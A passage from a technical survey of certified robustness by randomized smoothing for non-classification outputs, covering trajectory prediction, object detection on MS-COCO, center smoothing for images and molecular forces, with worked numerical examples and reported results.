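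*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) centres its certificate on the true path. It considers the event that the average distance between the predicted and true paths stays below a threshold, such as 2 metres. If this event has probability p under noise, it remains more likely than not for every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). The algorithm needs the true path as an input, so a car can't run it on the road.

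Many of these models return a set of possible paths, so TrajRS offers two versions of the event. One requires only the path closest to the truth to be within the threshold. The other requires every path to be, although in practice the algorithm accepts a noisy input if there is enough statistical confidence that at least 99% of its paths pass. On one pedestrian, with σ = 0.3, two of four models had a certified radius of 0.73 metres at every threshold from 2 to 5 metres, which is close to the most that 1,000 noisy copies allow. The other two had no certificate at a threshold of 2 metres, and radii of 0.25 and 0.17 metres at a threshold of 3 metres.

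The TrajRS certificate applies to a yes-or-no verdict on whether most noisy runs are close enough to the truth. The procedure also returns a path, which it picks by grouping the noisy predictions. It checks that the path picked for the original input is close to the truth, but the theorem doesn't cover the path it would pick after an attack.

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) measured the error under attack but computed no certificates. They averaged 20 noisy copies, adding the noise either to the past positions or to the acceleration and steering that produced them. The attacks were restricted to physically possible driving, with limits of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre. On recordings from German roundabouts, the weakest attack raised the average error of the model Trajectron++ from 0.12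 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing the positions reduced the error under attack to 1.41 metres but raised the error without an attack to 0.34 metres. Training the model with noise on the acceleration and steering reduced the error under attack further, to 0.49 metres.

The benefit of smoothing depended heavily on the settings. When Schumann and colleagues added strong noise to the acceleration and steering of the same model without retraining it, the error under the weakest attack rose to 10.6 metres, twice the error without smoothing. Their experiment covers much larger perturbations than Bahari and colleagues' certificates, but its results apply only to the attacks they ran.

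### Several plausible futures

Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards a pillar one metre wide. In 60% of noisy runs the model predicts that she will pass 2 metres to the left of its centre, and in the other 40% that she will pass 2 metres to the right. With left as negative, the mean is −0.4 metres, which is inside the pillar. Dropping 20% from each end before averaging gives −0.67 metres, which is just outside the pillar but on neither predicted path. The median is −2 metres, which is one of the predicted paths, but it does not show that she may go right.

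If she has three or more possible paths, the median can fail too, because combining her median sideways position with her median forward position may give a point on none of them.

Neither kind of certificate solves this problem. With the two paths and a perturbation of length σ/2, the median's certified interval runs from −2 to 2, which includes the pillar. Certifying that the median stays within one metre of the truth does no better. If she goes left, p_A is 0.6 and the median has a certified radius of 0.25σ. If she goes right, p_A is 0.4 and there is no certificate, even though the model assigned a 40% probability to the path she took.

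When a model returns 20 paths, Bahari and colleagues keep only the one closest to the true path before they smooth. This reduced the certified distance from 0.99 to 0.51 metres and the error from 1.13 to 0.39. But this step requires the true path, and the method was attractive because it didn't. A car can't know the true path in advance, so the smaller figures describe a predictor it couldn't use.

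Figueiredo and colleagues smooth each possible future separately. Their method, clustered smoothing, first runs the model on noisy copies of the input and groups the outputs. It draws a box around most of the outputs in each group and assigns every possible output to the nearest box, which divides the output space into one cell per future. It then applies α-smoothing within each cell to get a trimmed mean. The final prediction is one of these means, chosen at random with probability equal to its cell's share of the noisy outputs.

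For the pedestrian, the smoothed model returns −2 (left) with probability 0.6 and 2 (right) with probability 0.4. After a perturbation of σ/2, the event bound keeps the probability of left between 0.40 and 0.77, and that of right between 0.23 and 0.60. An attack of this size therefore cannot hide either path from the car's planner, and the prediction assigns no probability to her being inside the pillar.

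The general certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the prediction lands in one of the boxes. Each box contributes a sum over s, the possible number of noisy copies in its cell. Each term multiplies three probabilities: that the cell contains s copies, that the cell is chosen (s/n), and that few enough of the s outputs miss the box for trimming to remove them all. An attack can change the cells' probabilities, but they must still add up to 1, so the method searches for the combination that gives the lowest total.

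In a driving simulator, Figueiredo and colleagues predicted whether another driver would turn left across a car's path or wait. The car went ahead if the predicted chance of the other driver waiting was above 95%. Both vehicles went in 2.5% of 200 cases with clustered smoothing, compared with 7.5% for plain averaging and 16.5% for α-smoothing. α-smoothing probably did worst because trimming removes the less likely future, which here is the dangerous one. These figures would mean more alongside the number of times the car waited needlessly, because a car that never moved would have a rate of zero.

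The certificate requires the cells to stay the same for every perturbed input, which is hard to ensure on the road because the method builds them from noisy copies of the input it receives. If an attacker has already altered that input, the cells may differ from those the original would have produced, and the theorem doesn't cover that change. Fixing the cells in advance, for example from the layout of the junction, would avoid the problem. The guarantee can also weaken as the number of futures grows.

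### What a user can conclude before the truth is known

Suppose a car receives a pedestrian's past positions, which an attacker may have altered by up to the input radius. Median smoothing gives an interval around the car's prediction. The original positions lie within the input radius of the altered ones, so the interval also contains the prediction the car would have made without the attack. The interval therefore bounds how far an attack could have moved the prediction, whether or not one took place, but it doesn't show whether either prediction is right.

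The car can't compute a certificate centred on the truth for this pedestrian, because that would require her future path, but a developer can use one in testing. If predictions for 90% of test cases stay within 2 metres of the truth under every perturbation up to the input radius, the developer can expect a similar rate on new cases that resemble the test set. This rate reflects both accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't identify which new cases will fail.

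For a decision about a single input, the certificate has to be centred on the prediction, and evidence about accuracy has to come from another source, such as conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set an interval that contains the truth at a stated rate. Bahari and colleagues point out that this rate depends on the noise in the data used to set the interval, so an attack can invalidate it. Smoothing can address this by limiting how far an attack can shift the prediction, and the interval can then be widened by that limit. If an interval of 1 metre either side of the prediction contains the truth in 95% of cases without an attack, and the certificate limits the shift to 0.5 metres, then an interval of 1.5 metres either side contains the truth in at least 95% of cases under attack, apart from the certificate's failure probability.

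## Object detection as a regression problem

The pedestrian positions in the last section would normally come from an object detector, a model that finds the objects in an image and draws a box around each one. Each box is four numbers, but median smoothing can't be applied directly because the length and order of the detector's list of boxes can change from one noisy copy of the image to the next. Chiang and colleagues solved this by turning the list into a fixed set of numbers, which gave them the first certificate for a full-scale detector.

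### What a detector returns

Each entry in the list has a box, a label such as "car", and an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. Two opposite corners, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), define the box. Most detectors first produce far more boxes than there are objects, with several around the same object. Non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. It discards boxes with low scores, then repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring box that remains and deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, until no boxes are left to process.

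Median smoothing requires each output number to represent the same quantity on every noisy copy of the image. Suppose an image shows two cars, whose boxes begin 100 and 400 pixels from the left edge, and the detector lists the boxes by score. If each car has the higher score on half of the copies, the first listed box begins at 100 on half of them and at 400 on the rest. The certified interval for that box's left edge then runs from 100 to 400, although the detector found both cars in the same places on every copy.

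### Turning the list into a fixed set of numbers

Chiang and colleagues put a denoiser before the detector and an encoding step after it, and treat the whole sequence as the base model, so they do not need to retrain the detector or analyse its internal steps, including non-maximum suppression.

The encoding first sorts the boxes, either by score or by the position of their centres. Sorting by position fixes the example above, because the left car always comes first. But one unreliable detection can widen the interval for every place after it in the list. Suppose the detector also finds a dog to the left of both cars on 20% of the copies. On those copies the dog takes first place and each car moves down by one. Second place then holds the right car on 80% of the copies and the left car on 20%, so its interval has to cover both.

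To limit the damage, the encoding divides the boxes into bins and keeps a separate list for each. The bins can depend on the label, on which cell of a 3 × 3 grid contains the box's centre, or on both. With label bins, the dog no longer affects the cars. With location bins, however, noise can move a box whose centre is close to a grid line back and forth between two cells, and neither bin may contain the box often enough for a certificate.

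The encoding fills the unused places in each bin with infinity, so that every copy gives the same number of values. With Chiang and colleagues' settings, the certified interval runs from the 102nd to the 1,899th of 2,000 sorted values. If a place is empty on 102 or more copies, the interval's upper end is infinite and there is no certificate for the box, so the detector has to find an object on about 95% of the copies. If a place is filled on at least 102 copies, the interval's lower end is finite, and the certificate has to allow for an attack that makes a box appear there.

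The method treats the label as a fifth number and accepts it only if the two ends of its interval coincide. Without label bins, the result depends on the arbitrary numbering of the labels. For example, a label is accepted if 4% of the copies have a lower-numbered label and 4% a higher-numbered one, but rejected if all 8% are on the same side. Label bins avoid this because every box in a bin has the same label.

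### The worst box within the intervals

The next step is to find the worst match between the true box and any box within these intervals. The usual measure is IoU, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Chiang and colleagues call a box certifiably correct if its label is certified and every box within the intervals has an IoU with the true box above a threshold, 0.5 in their experiments.

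When each of a predicted box's four coordinates can vary within an interval, finding the worst-case IoU with the true box only requires checking the 16 boxes that have every coordinate at one end of its interval. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) show in *Verification for Object Detection* that, whatever the other three coordinates are, IoU rises as a coordinate approaches its true value and falls as it moves away, so the lowest IoU over an interval is at one of its ends. If the intervals for opposite sides of the box overlap, the box could shrink to nothing, so the worst-case IoU is zero.

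Suppose a smoothed box exactly matches a true box of 100 by 100 pixels, and each coordinate is certified to within 10 pixels. In the worst case, the smoothed box shrinks to 80 by 80, which gives an IoU of 6,400/10,000 = 0.64 and passes the threshold. Growing to 120 by 120 would give 0.69, and shifting by 10 pixels along both axes would give 0.68. If the coordinates are certified only to within 15 pixels, the box can shrink to 70 by 70, which gives an IoU of 0.49 and fails the threshold.

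This box can tolerate at most about 14.6 pixels per coordinate. The tolerance is proportional to the object's size, so a 20-pixel object would need coordinates certified to within 3 pixels. Any error in the smoothed box reduces this tolerance. If the box were 10 pixels too far to the right, intervals of 10 pixels either way would give a worst-case IoU of 0.55 instead of 0.64.

Checking whether a box is certifiably correct requires the true box, so only a developer with a labelled test set can do it. A car on the road could instead compute the worst-case IoU with its own smoothed box, which would bound how far an attack can move the box.

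### Results on MS-COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on all 5,000 test images of MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Their main detector was YOLOv3, which other researchers had already trained on ordinary images. They used the settings given earlier, with σ = 0.25 and an input radius of 0.36. On a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, a perturbation of length 0.36 can change about 8,400 of the 921,600 pixel values by one step out of 255. Changing every value by one step would take a perturbation of length 3.8, about ten times the input radius.

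Researchers score detectors by recall, the share of true objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. Accepting boxes with lower scores usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the score threshold varies. The certified versions are:

certified recall = certifiably correct boxes ÷ true objects

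certified precision = certifiably correct boxes ÷ the most boxes the smoothed model could return under attack

To bound the number of boxes that could appear under attack, the method has to count every place in every bin that an attack might fill. Chiang and colleagues computed both measures at score thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and used the area under the resulting step curve as a lower bound on certified average precision.

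The table lists average precision without an attack, then certified average precision, for each way of encoding the boxes. YOLOv3 without smoothing scored 48.7%.

| Bins | Sorted by score | Sorted by position | Sorted by position, no denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% / 1.2% | 21.5% / 1.2% | 5.9% / 0.1% |
| Label | 25.3% / 2.7% | 29.8% / 3.3% | 8.6% / 0.3% |
| Location | 27.5% / 3.2% | 28.9% / 2.7% | 8.0% / 0.3% |
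| Label and location | 30.3% / 4.0% | 32.0% / 4.2% | 9.5% / 0.4% |

The best version loses about a third of YOLOv3's average precision and certifies very little of the rest. For every choice of bins, sorting by position improved average precision when there was no attack, but with location bins alone it reduced the certified score.

The certified average precision of 4.2% is lower than the share of objects that have a certificate. With a score threshold of 0.8, the best version found 20.9% of the objects and had a certified recall of 11.4%, so more than half of the objects it found would stay found under any perturbation within the input radius. Precision fell much further, from 91.9% to 29.7%, because the certificate has to allow for 1.7 times as many boxes as the smoothed model returned without an attack. Average precision combines the two losses, and the product of 11.4% and 29.7% already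 accounts for 3.4 of the 4.2 points.

A box that appears on between 5% and 95% of the copies lowers certified precision, because it is too unreliable to count as certifiably correct but common enough to count among the boxes that might appear. Lowering the score threshold to 0.1 lets in more of these boxes. It raised certified recall to 14.7% but reduced certified precision to 10.1%.

Increasing the input radius also lowers certified precision and recall. On the first 500 images, with a score threshold of 0.8, the smoothed model had a precision of 89% and a recall of 16% without an attack. Certified precision and recall were 63% and 13% for an input radius of 0.10, and 16% and 7% for a radius of 0.50.

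Chiang and colleagues also tried two detectors that first propose regions and then classify them. Smoothing reduced the average precision of Mask R-CNN from 51.3% to 30.5% and that of Faster R-CNN from 50.5% to 29.9%. Both detectors were better than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified scores were only 1.7% and 1.5%. In this comparison, smoothed YOLOv3 had an average precision of 31.93% and a certified score of 4.21%, slightly different from the 32.04% and 4.18% used for the table above.

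### Combining separate certificates

The 99.999% confidence in Chiang and colleagues' settings applies to each end of each interval separately. A box has five numbers, each with an interval, so the probability that at least one of its ten ends fails can reach 0.0001. For an image with ten boxes it can reach 0.001, the same as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter allowed for a classifier. Certified precision also requires the limit on the number of boxes to hold in every bin. MS-COCO has 80 types of object, which makes 720 bins with a 3 × 3 grid, and the probability that the limit fails in at least one bin can reach 0.007 per image.

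Correcting for this would make the requirement on the detector only slightly stricter. Even if the failure probability now allowed for one number were split among 100,000, the detector would need to find each object on about 96% of the copies instead of 95%.

Like the three shares whose medians didn't add up to 1, the separate medians of the coordinates may form a box that the detector never produced. Chiang and colleagues write that the method picks one of two competing boxes instead of averaging them, but this can fail when three boxes compete. Suppose three cars compete for one place in a bin, and the detector finds each of them on a third of the copies:

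| | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Second car | 50 | 90 | 100 | 140 |
| Third car | 100 | 140 | 0 | 40 |
| Separate medians | 50 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

The smoothed box doesn't overlap any of the three cars, but the certificate is still valid. The interval for x₁ runs from 0 to 100 and the interval for x₂ from 40 to 140. These intervals overlap, so the worst-case IoU is zero. A box is certifiably correct only if every box within its intervals matches the true object, including the box of separate medians, even if the detector never produced it. Taking separate medians can therefore make the smoothed model less accurate, but it cannot make a wrong box count as certifiably correct.

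### How loose is the certificate?

After a reviewer asked for an attack designed for the smoothed model, Chiang and colleagues adapted Dense Adversary Generation, which targets a detector's classification stage. The attack changed the image in 20 steps and estimated the best direction for each step from five noisy copies. It reduced recall by only 1.1%, and they concluded that the certificate is probably quite loose.

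The experiment can't establish this by itself. The worst possible recall lies between the certified recall and the recall under the strongest known attack. A wide gap could mean the certificate is loose or the attack is weak. This attack may well have been weak, because five copies give only a rough estimate of how a median over many copies responds to a change in the image. A stronger attack might also exploit the encoding, by adding a false box at the front of a bin or moving a box's centre across a grid line. Recall also doesn't count false boxes, and most of the certified loss is in precision.

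The certified bound is probably somewhat loose, however. The worst-case IoU assumes that one perturbation can push all four coordinates to their worst ends at once, which may be impossible for a real detector. The percentile lemma also allows for a base model that is as sensitive as possible in the direction of the attack. Measuring how much these assumptions loosen the bound would require a nearly exhaustive search for attacks, which is infeasible over 900,000 pixel values.

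### A certificate for a single vehicle

Such a search is possible when the attacker controls only one number. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses median smoothing to certify detectors that locate the car ahead in three dimensions. Some of these detectors combine a camera image with a lidar scan, a set of points measured by laser. The attacker can either turn the car ahead by up to 30 degrees or change its distance within a range of 10 to 15 metres. The method uses only the box with the highest confidence score, so it needs no sorting or bins.

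Turning a car changes too many pixels for one smoothing certificate to cover. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees, compute a certificate at each step that reaches far enough to cover the angles in between, and take the worst result. They add noise of level σₓ to the image and σₚ to the lidar points. If Mₓ and Mₚ are the largest distances from any allowed image and scan to those at the nearest step, the percentile lemma applies with ε/σ replaced by

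√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).

The rotation tests used 62 scenes from a driving simulator. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the fusion detector CLOCs had a certified confidence score above 0.8 in 50% of the scenes. The share under attack, found by searching at intervals of 0.01 degrees, was also 50%, so the certificate for the score was tight. For boxes with an IoU above 0.5, the certified share was 53%, but the share under attack was 98%. For FocalsConv, another fusion detector, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the certified share was 0% and the share under attack was 100%.

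Because the search covers almost every possible rotation, the gap must come mostly from the certificate. Bounding a single number worked well here, but combining the bounds on several numbers into a bound on IoU made the certificate much looser. This loss may be smaller for the two-dimensional boxes in MS-COCO, because Huang and colleagues' bound for rotated three-dimensional boxes needs further approximations.

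The 53% can't be compared directly with Chiang and colleagues' 4.2%, because Huang and colleagues trained their detectors on noisy data, looked for one large vehicle, and allowed only one kind of change at a time. Their certificate has a failure probability of 0.05 and assumes that, within each small step, the image and scan change most at the ends of the step. They checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

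### Other routes to a certified detector

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) surveys certified object detection and names only Chiang and colleagues' method under randomized smoothing. It omits COMMIT and Kumar and Goldstein's center-smoothing certificate for a face detector. Neither seems to have raised the certified score on MS-COCO. Lébé and colleagues' main objection to median smoothing is its running time. A detector that takes 10 milliseconds per image would need 20 seconds for 2,000 copies, far too long for a moving car.

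Formal verification computes bounds on a network's output directly, without sampling. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues did this for networks with only a few layers that locate a single runway or handwritten digit. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate that simple versions of this calculation would need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a detector as large as YOLO.

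Liu and colleagues instead test an unmodified detector on random perturbations. With 37,000 samples, they can show with 98% confidence that an object stays detected under at least 98% of the perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution. These perturbations can change every pixel value by one or two steps out of 255. In use, the detector runs only once per image. This is useful evidence about sensor noise, but an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random and needs only one that works, which could be among the remaining 2%.

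Attackers can also put a printed patch in the scene. The patch may completely change a small area of the image, which is a far larger change than a Euclidean limit of 0.36 allows. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies that a detector still finds certain objects despite such a patch. It masks parts of the image instead of adding noise, and at least one of the masks hides the whole patch.

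Lébé and colleagues change the detector itself by limiting how much most of its layers can amplify a change in their input. This needs no extra runs of the detector. On Pascal VOC, another set of labelled photographs, attacks of length 3.0 reduced an ordinary detector's average precision from 78.7% to 2.6% or less. The modified detector's average precision was lower without an attack, at 56.6%, but stayed between 16.6% and 52.0% under attack, depending on the attack. These figures cover only the six attacks they tried. They did not limit the part of the network that predicts box coordinates, and nobody has yet turned this approach into a certificate for object detection.

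## Limit how far the whole output moves: center smoothing

Combining the limits on each coordinate of a box into a limit on IoU makes them much weaker. Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing avoids this step by measuring the distance between whole outputs. The distance can be 1 minus IoU for boxes, and an estimate of how different two images look to a person for images. The method certifies that no perturbation within the input radius moves the smoothed output further than a stated distance.

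Researchers already score boxes by IoU and images by similarity, so the certificate is in the same units as the score. A single bound covers the whole output, whatever its size, so the method doesn't have to certify each pixel of an image separately. The output can also be something other than a list of numbers, such as a set, as long as there is a way to measure the distance between two sets.

### The centre of the smallest ball

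Let d(a, b) be the chosen distance between two outputs. A ball of radius r around an output z contains every output within distance r of z. The smoothed model g returns, at an input x,

g(x) = the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the noisy outputs f(x + noise).

If several balls tie for smallest, the model may return the centre of any of them.

For single numbers, a ball is an interval. If the noisy outputs are 0, 1, 2, 10 and 20, the smallest interval that holds at least half of them runs from 0 to 2, so the smoothed output is its centre, 1. The median is 2 and the mean is 6.6. Changing the 20 to 20,000 would not change the smoothed output. Like the median, the centre resists outliers, and the method works without known limits on the output.

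### Why the centre can't move far

Choose a radius R large enough that the ball of radius R around g(x) would still hold more than half of the noisy outputs after any perturbation of length up to ε. The theorem states that for every such perturbed input x′,

d(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ 2R.

The proof compares two balls that contain outputs for noisy copies of x′. R is large enough that the ball of radius R around g(x) holds more than half of these outputs. The smallest ball that holds at least half of them is centred at g(x′) and has radius r′. The two shares add up to more than 1, so the balls have a point y in common. Since y is within R of g(x) and within r′ of g(x′), the centres are at most R + r′ apart by the triangle inequality. The ball around g(x) also holds at least half of the outputs, so r′ can't exceed R. The centres are therefore at most 2R apart.

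We get R by applying the event bound to the event that the output falls inside the ball around g(x). To keep the probability of this event above one half after the perturbation, the ball must contain more than a fraction Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs at x, which is 84% for ε = σ and 98% for ε = 2σ.

The theorem holds for almost any kind of output, but this generality makes its bound weaker than median smoothing's when the output is a single number. Suppose the noisy outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and ε = σ. The percentile lemma limits the median's movement to 1. A ball around the centre needs a radius of 1.41 to hold 84% of the outputs, and center smoothing limits the movement to twice that radius, or 2.8.

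### From the definition to an algorithm

Finding the smallest ball exactly is NP-complete for some distances, so no known method is fast in every case. Kumar and Goldstein therefore run the base model on n noisy copies and return the output with the smallest median distance to the others.

This shortcut increases the certified distance from 2R to 3R. If the smallest ball has radius r, every output inside it is within r of the centre, so any two are at most 2r apart. A ball of radius 2r around any one of them therefore contains at least half of the outputs. The median distance from the output the algorithm picks is no larger, so its ball has a radius of at most 2r. In the proof, this raises the limit on r′ from R to 2R, which accounts for the extra R.

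The shortcut also guarantees that the smoothed output is one the base model produced. In the example where three cars could fill the same place, taking separate medians gave a box that overlapped none of them. Center smoothing would return one car's box, but the certificate would be useless because the noisy boxes differ so much.

Since the algorithm works from samples, it needs a safety margin, Δ. The ball around the original output must keep more than 1/2 + Δ of the noisy outputs after any perturbation, while the ball at the perturbed input may hold as little as 1/2 − Δ, so the two shares still add up to more than 1. Kumar and Goldstein used Δ = 0.05 in most of their experiments.

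The algorithm then checks its choice on n fresh copies, as Cohen and colleagues' procedure does, and computes the share of their outputs that falls inside the ball. It subtracts √(ln(400)/(2n)) for sampling error, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.005, and abstains if the result is below 1/2 − Δ. With 10,000 copies, it subtracts 0.017, so it abstains if the ball holds less than 46.7% of the fresh outputs.

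This should happen rarely, since the expected share is close to 50% and its sampling error is about half a percentage point. Unlike a smoothed classifier, center smoothing returns an output even if the noisy outputs differ widely, but the certified distance is then large.

To find R, the algorithm runs the base model on m more noisy copies and sorts the distances from the chosen output. The ball has to hold a share

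p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ) + ε/σ)

of the noisy outputs. For Δ = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(0.55) is 0.126, so p is Φ(1.126) ≈ 0.87 for ε = σ and Φ(2.126) ≈ 0.98 for ε = 2σ. The algorithm adds √(ln(200)/(2m)) to p for sampling error, takes the distance at that quantile as R, and reports 3R. The total failure probability is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for Cohen and colleagues' classifier. Unlike the certificate for an exact median, this one covers the outputs that the sampling procedure actually returns.

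The allowance for sampling error is small with a million copies (0.0016) but can matter a great deal with 10,000 (0.016). At ε = 2σ, the larger allowance raises the required share from 0.983 to 0.9995, so R is the 9,996th of the 10,000 sorted distances. At ε = 2.02σ, the required share would exceed 1 and there would be no certificate. The allowance is larger than necessary because it comes from an inequality that covers every quantile at once. The binomial calculation that Chiang and colleagues used for the median would give the same failure probability with R at about the 9,865th distance.

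### Which distances are allowed

The proof requires the distance to be the same in both directions and to satisfy the triangle inequality. A distance that depends on direction can be made symmetric by taking the larger of its two values. The proof still holds if two different outputs are at distance zero.

An approximate triangle inequality is enough, at a price. For a constant γ, it states that

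d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c)).

Squared distances satisfy this with γ = 2. A smaller γ fails for the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, where the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4 but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

Perceptual distances are often of this kind. LPIPS, a common one, passes both pictures through a neural network and adds up the weighted squared differences between their features, the numbers the network computes from each picture. With γ = 2, the radius of the chosen output's ball can be 2γ = 4 times the smallest radius instead of twice, and the last step of the proof multiplies the sum by γ again, so the certified distance becomes γ(1 + 2γ)R = 10R.

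The factor of 10 applies to a squared quantity, so it is close to the factor of 3 for an ordinary distance. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, point out that the square root of cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, satisfies the ordinary triangle inequality. The same is true of the square root of LPIPS as defined above. Taking the square root doesn't change which output is closest to the others, so the algorithm picks the same output and certifies three times the square root of R. Squaring this gives 9R, slightly better than 10R.

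### Face boxes, generated pictures and reconstructions

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on four tasks, using 50 random examples for each setting. Certifying one example took one to three minutes on a single graphics card.

| Task | What the attacker changes | Distance | Input radius | Copies for the output | Copies for the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a face | The photograph | 1 − IoU | 0.1 to 0.5 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
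| Generating a picture | The 128 numbers that determine it | LPIPS | 0.01 to 0.05 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Compressing and restoring an image | The image | Total variation | 0.2 to 1.0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reconstructing an image from measurements | The 256 measurements | Total variation | 0.2 to 1.0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The face detection experiment used MTCNN, a ready-made detector, on celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. With ε = 2σ, the median certified distance stayed below 0.2 at every input radius. For a typical photograph, the box under attack therefore overlaps the smoothed box by at least 80%. Since the certified distance is 3R, R must have been below 0.067, so almost all of the 10,000 noisy boxes overlapped the chosen one by more than 93%.

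This result is hard to compare with the certified average precision of 4.2% on MS-COCO, which looks far worse, because the tasks are very different. A portrait usually has one large face, whereas an MS-COCO photograph may have many small objects of different types. The face certificate also limits only how far the smoothed box can move, not how far it is from the true box.

A developer who knows the true box can use the triangle inequality to get a guarantee about accuracy. If the smoothed box has an IoU of 0.9 with the true box, the distance between them is 0.1. An attack can add at most 0.2 to that distance, so the IoU stays at 0.7 or above.

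The experiments on generated pictures used BigGAN, a model that turns a list of 128 numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. The smoothed pictures looked much like the originals, but the certified distance grew quickly with the input radius because of the factor of 10. The input radii were also very small. A latent vector drawn from a standard normal distribution has a length of about 11, so a perturbation of length 0.05 is less than half a percent of that.

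Storing thousands of pictures and comparing every pair takes too much memory and time, so for BigGAN the algorithm chose the centre from only about 30 candidates. It compared each with the 2,000 noisy pictures, which it generated in batches of 150. At least half of the noisy outputs lie in the smallest ball, so the chance that all 30 candidates fall outside it is less than one in a billion.

The other two tasks used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The distance between two images was the total variation of their difference, which adds up how much the difference changes from each pixel to its neighbours. In both tasks, the certified distance increased with the input radius. The distance between the base model's output and the smoothed output stayed well below the certified distance, so smoothing changed the images relatively little. Models trained without noise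 had larger certified distances, and smoothing changed their outputs more.

Kumar and Goldstein note that the total variation distance can reach 1,458 for MNIST images and 5,766 for CIFAR-10 images. A certified distance that is small compared with these maxima can still allow a visible change. For example, a white spot of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background adds only 12 to the distance, less than 1% of the MNIST maximum. Brightening every pixel by the same amount adds nothing, so the certificate does not limit such a change.

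They also repeated these two tasks with Euclidean distance and compared the results with a bound for the mean of the noisy outputs. Center smoothing always did better. For ε = 2σ, the bound for the mean is 19.04 for MNIST and 37.69 for CIFAR-10. That bound is easy to beat because it uses only the range of possible pixel values. Two images can be at most 28 apart for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10.

### When a small distance allows a serious error

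As with median smoothing, the certificate doesn't show that the original output was right. An attack can also make an important change to the output that is small under the chosen distance.

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, attacked two neural networks that turn raw measurements from an MRI scanner into images. They searched for a tiny change in the measurements that would add a short white line to the centre of the reconstruction without changing the rest. They then compared the reconstructions with and without the attack by structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. For one network, VarNet, the average on brain scans was 0.98. A certificate that similarity stays above 0.98 could therefore permit a false detail that might mislead a doctor. The attack changed the other network's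 images much more, with an average similarity of 0.68 on the same type of scan.

Common image scores didn't reveal the attack either. Buğday and colleagues used them to compare each network's reconstruction with one from a classical method, hoping that false details would make the two differ more. The scores for attacked and unattacked scans overlapped almost completely. The researchers conclude that certified defences are needed, but a certificate would help only if the distance it bounds were sensitive to small details.

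Center smoothing allows such a distance. One option is to divide the image into small blocks and use the largest Euclidean difference in any block. This satisfies the triangle inequality, so the factor stays at 3, and a false line in one block counts fully even if a thousand other blocks are unchanged. But the certified distance would be small only if the noisy reconstructions agreed closely in every block, so it might be too large to be useful.

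Perceptual distances are also vulnerable to attack because they rely on neural networks. Croce and colleagues tested distances based on CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors, against people's judgments of which of two pictures was more similar to a third. Two versions of CLIP matched these judgments 82% and 85% of the time, but attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 4 on a 0–255 scale reduced both rates to zero. Training the 85% version on attacked pictures raised its rate to 91% without an attack and 72% under attack.

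The certificate remains valid in such cases because it limits the distance the network measures, but two pictures that look different to a person may have a small measured distance. This may be harder to exploit in BigGAN than in Croce and colleagues' tests, because someone who attacks BigGAN through its latent vector can't change each pixel freely. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) addresses the weakness with a perceptual distance that has its own certificate. Its network limits how fast the output can change as a picture changes. Croce and colleagues report that, when there is no attack, LipSim agrees with people noticeably less often.

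Center smoothing also works poorly when several outputs are plausible. In the earlier example of the pedestrian and the pillar, it returns the left path, which accounts for 60% of the noisy outputs. For a perturbation of σ/2, the ball must contain at least 69% of them, so it has to reach the right path, 4 metres away. The certified distance is 12 metres, three times the gap between the paths. Clustered smoothing suits such cases better. In a simulation of a drone that could fly round obstacles by several routes, Figueiredo and colleagues found that clustered smoothing led to 90% fewer collisions than the best earlier smoothing method.

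### Forces on atoms

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) applies center smoothing to a model that predicts the force on each atom in a molecule. If you rotate the molecule, the forces should rotate with it. Center smoothing preserves this property because rotating all the outputs leaves the distances between them unchanged. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can break it, because the result depends on the direction of the axes.

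The experiments covered eight molecules, with a noise level of 1 femtometre and input radii of up to 2 femtometres. The distance was the average error in the force on an atom. The average certified change was between 2 and 13 times smaller than the model's average test error, so perturbations of this size hardly affect its accuracy.

However, 2 femtometres is only about 1/50,000 of a typical chemical bond's length. The certified change grew roughly in proportion to the noise level, so it would probably exceed the model's ordinary error for perturbations of more than a few tens of femtometres. The certificate is meant mainly for small measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps, not for deliberate attacks.

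### Embeddings: the centre or the mean?

An embedding is a vector that represents an input, such as a photograph, so that similar inputs have similar vectors. Many models scale their embeddings to length 1, which bounds the outputs and makes their mean a serious alternative to the center.

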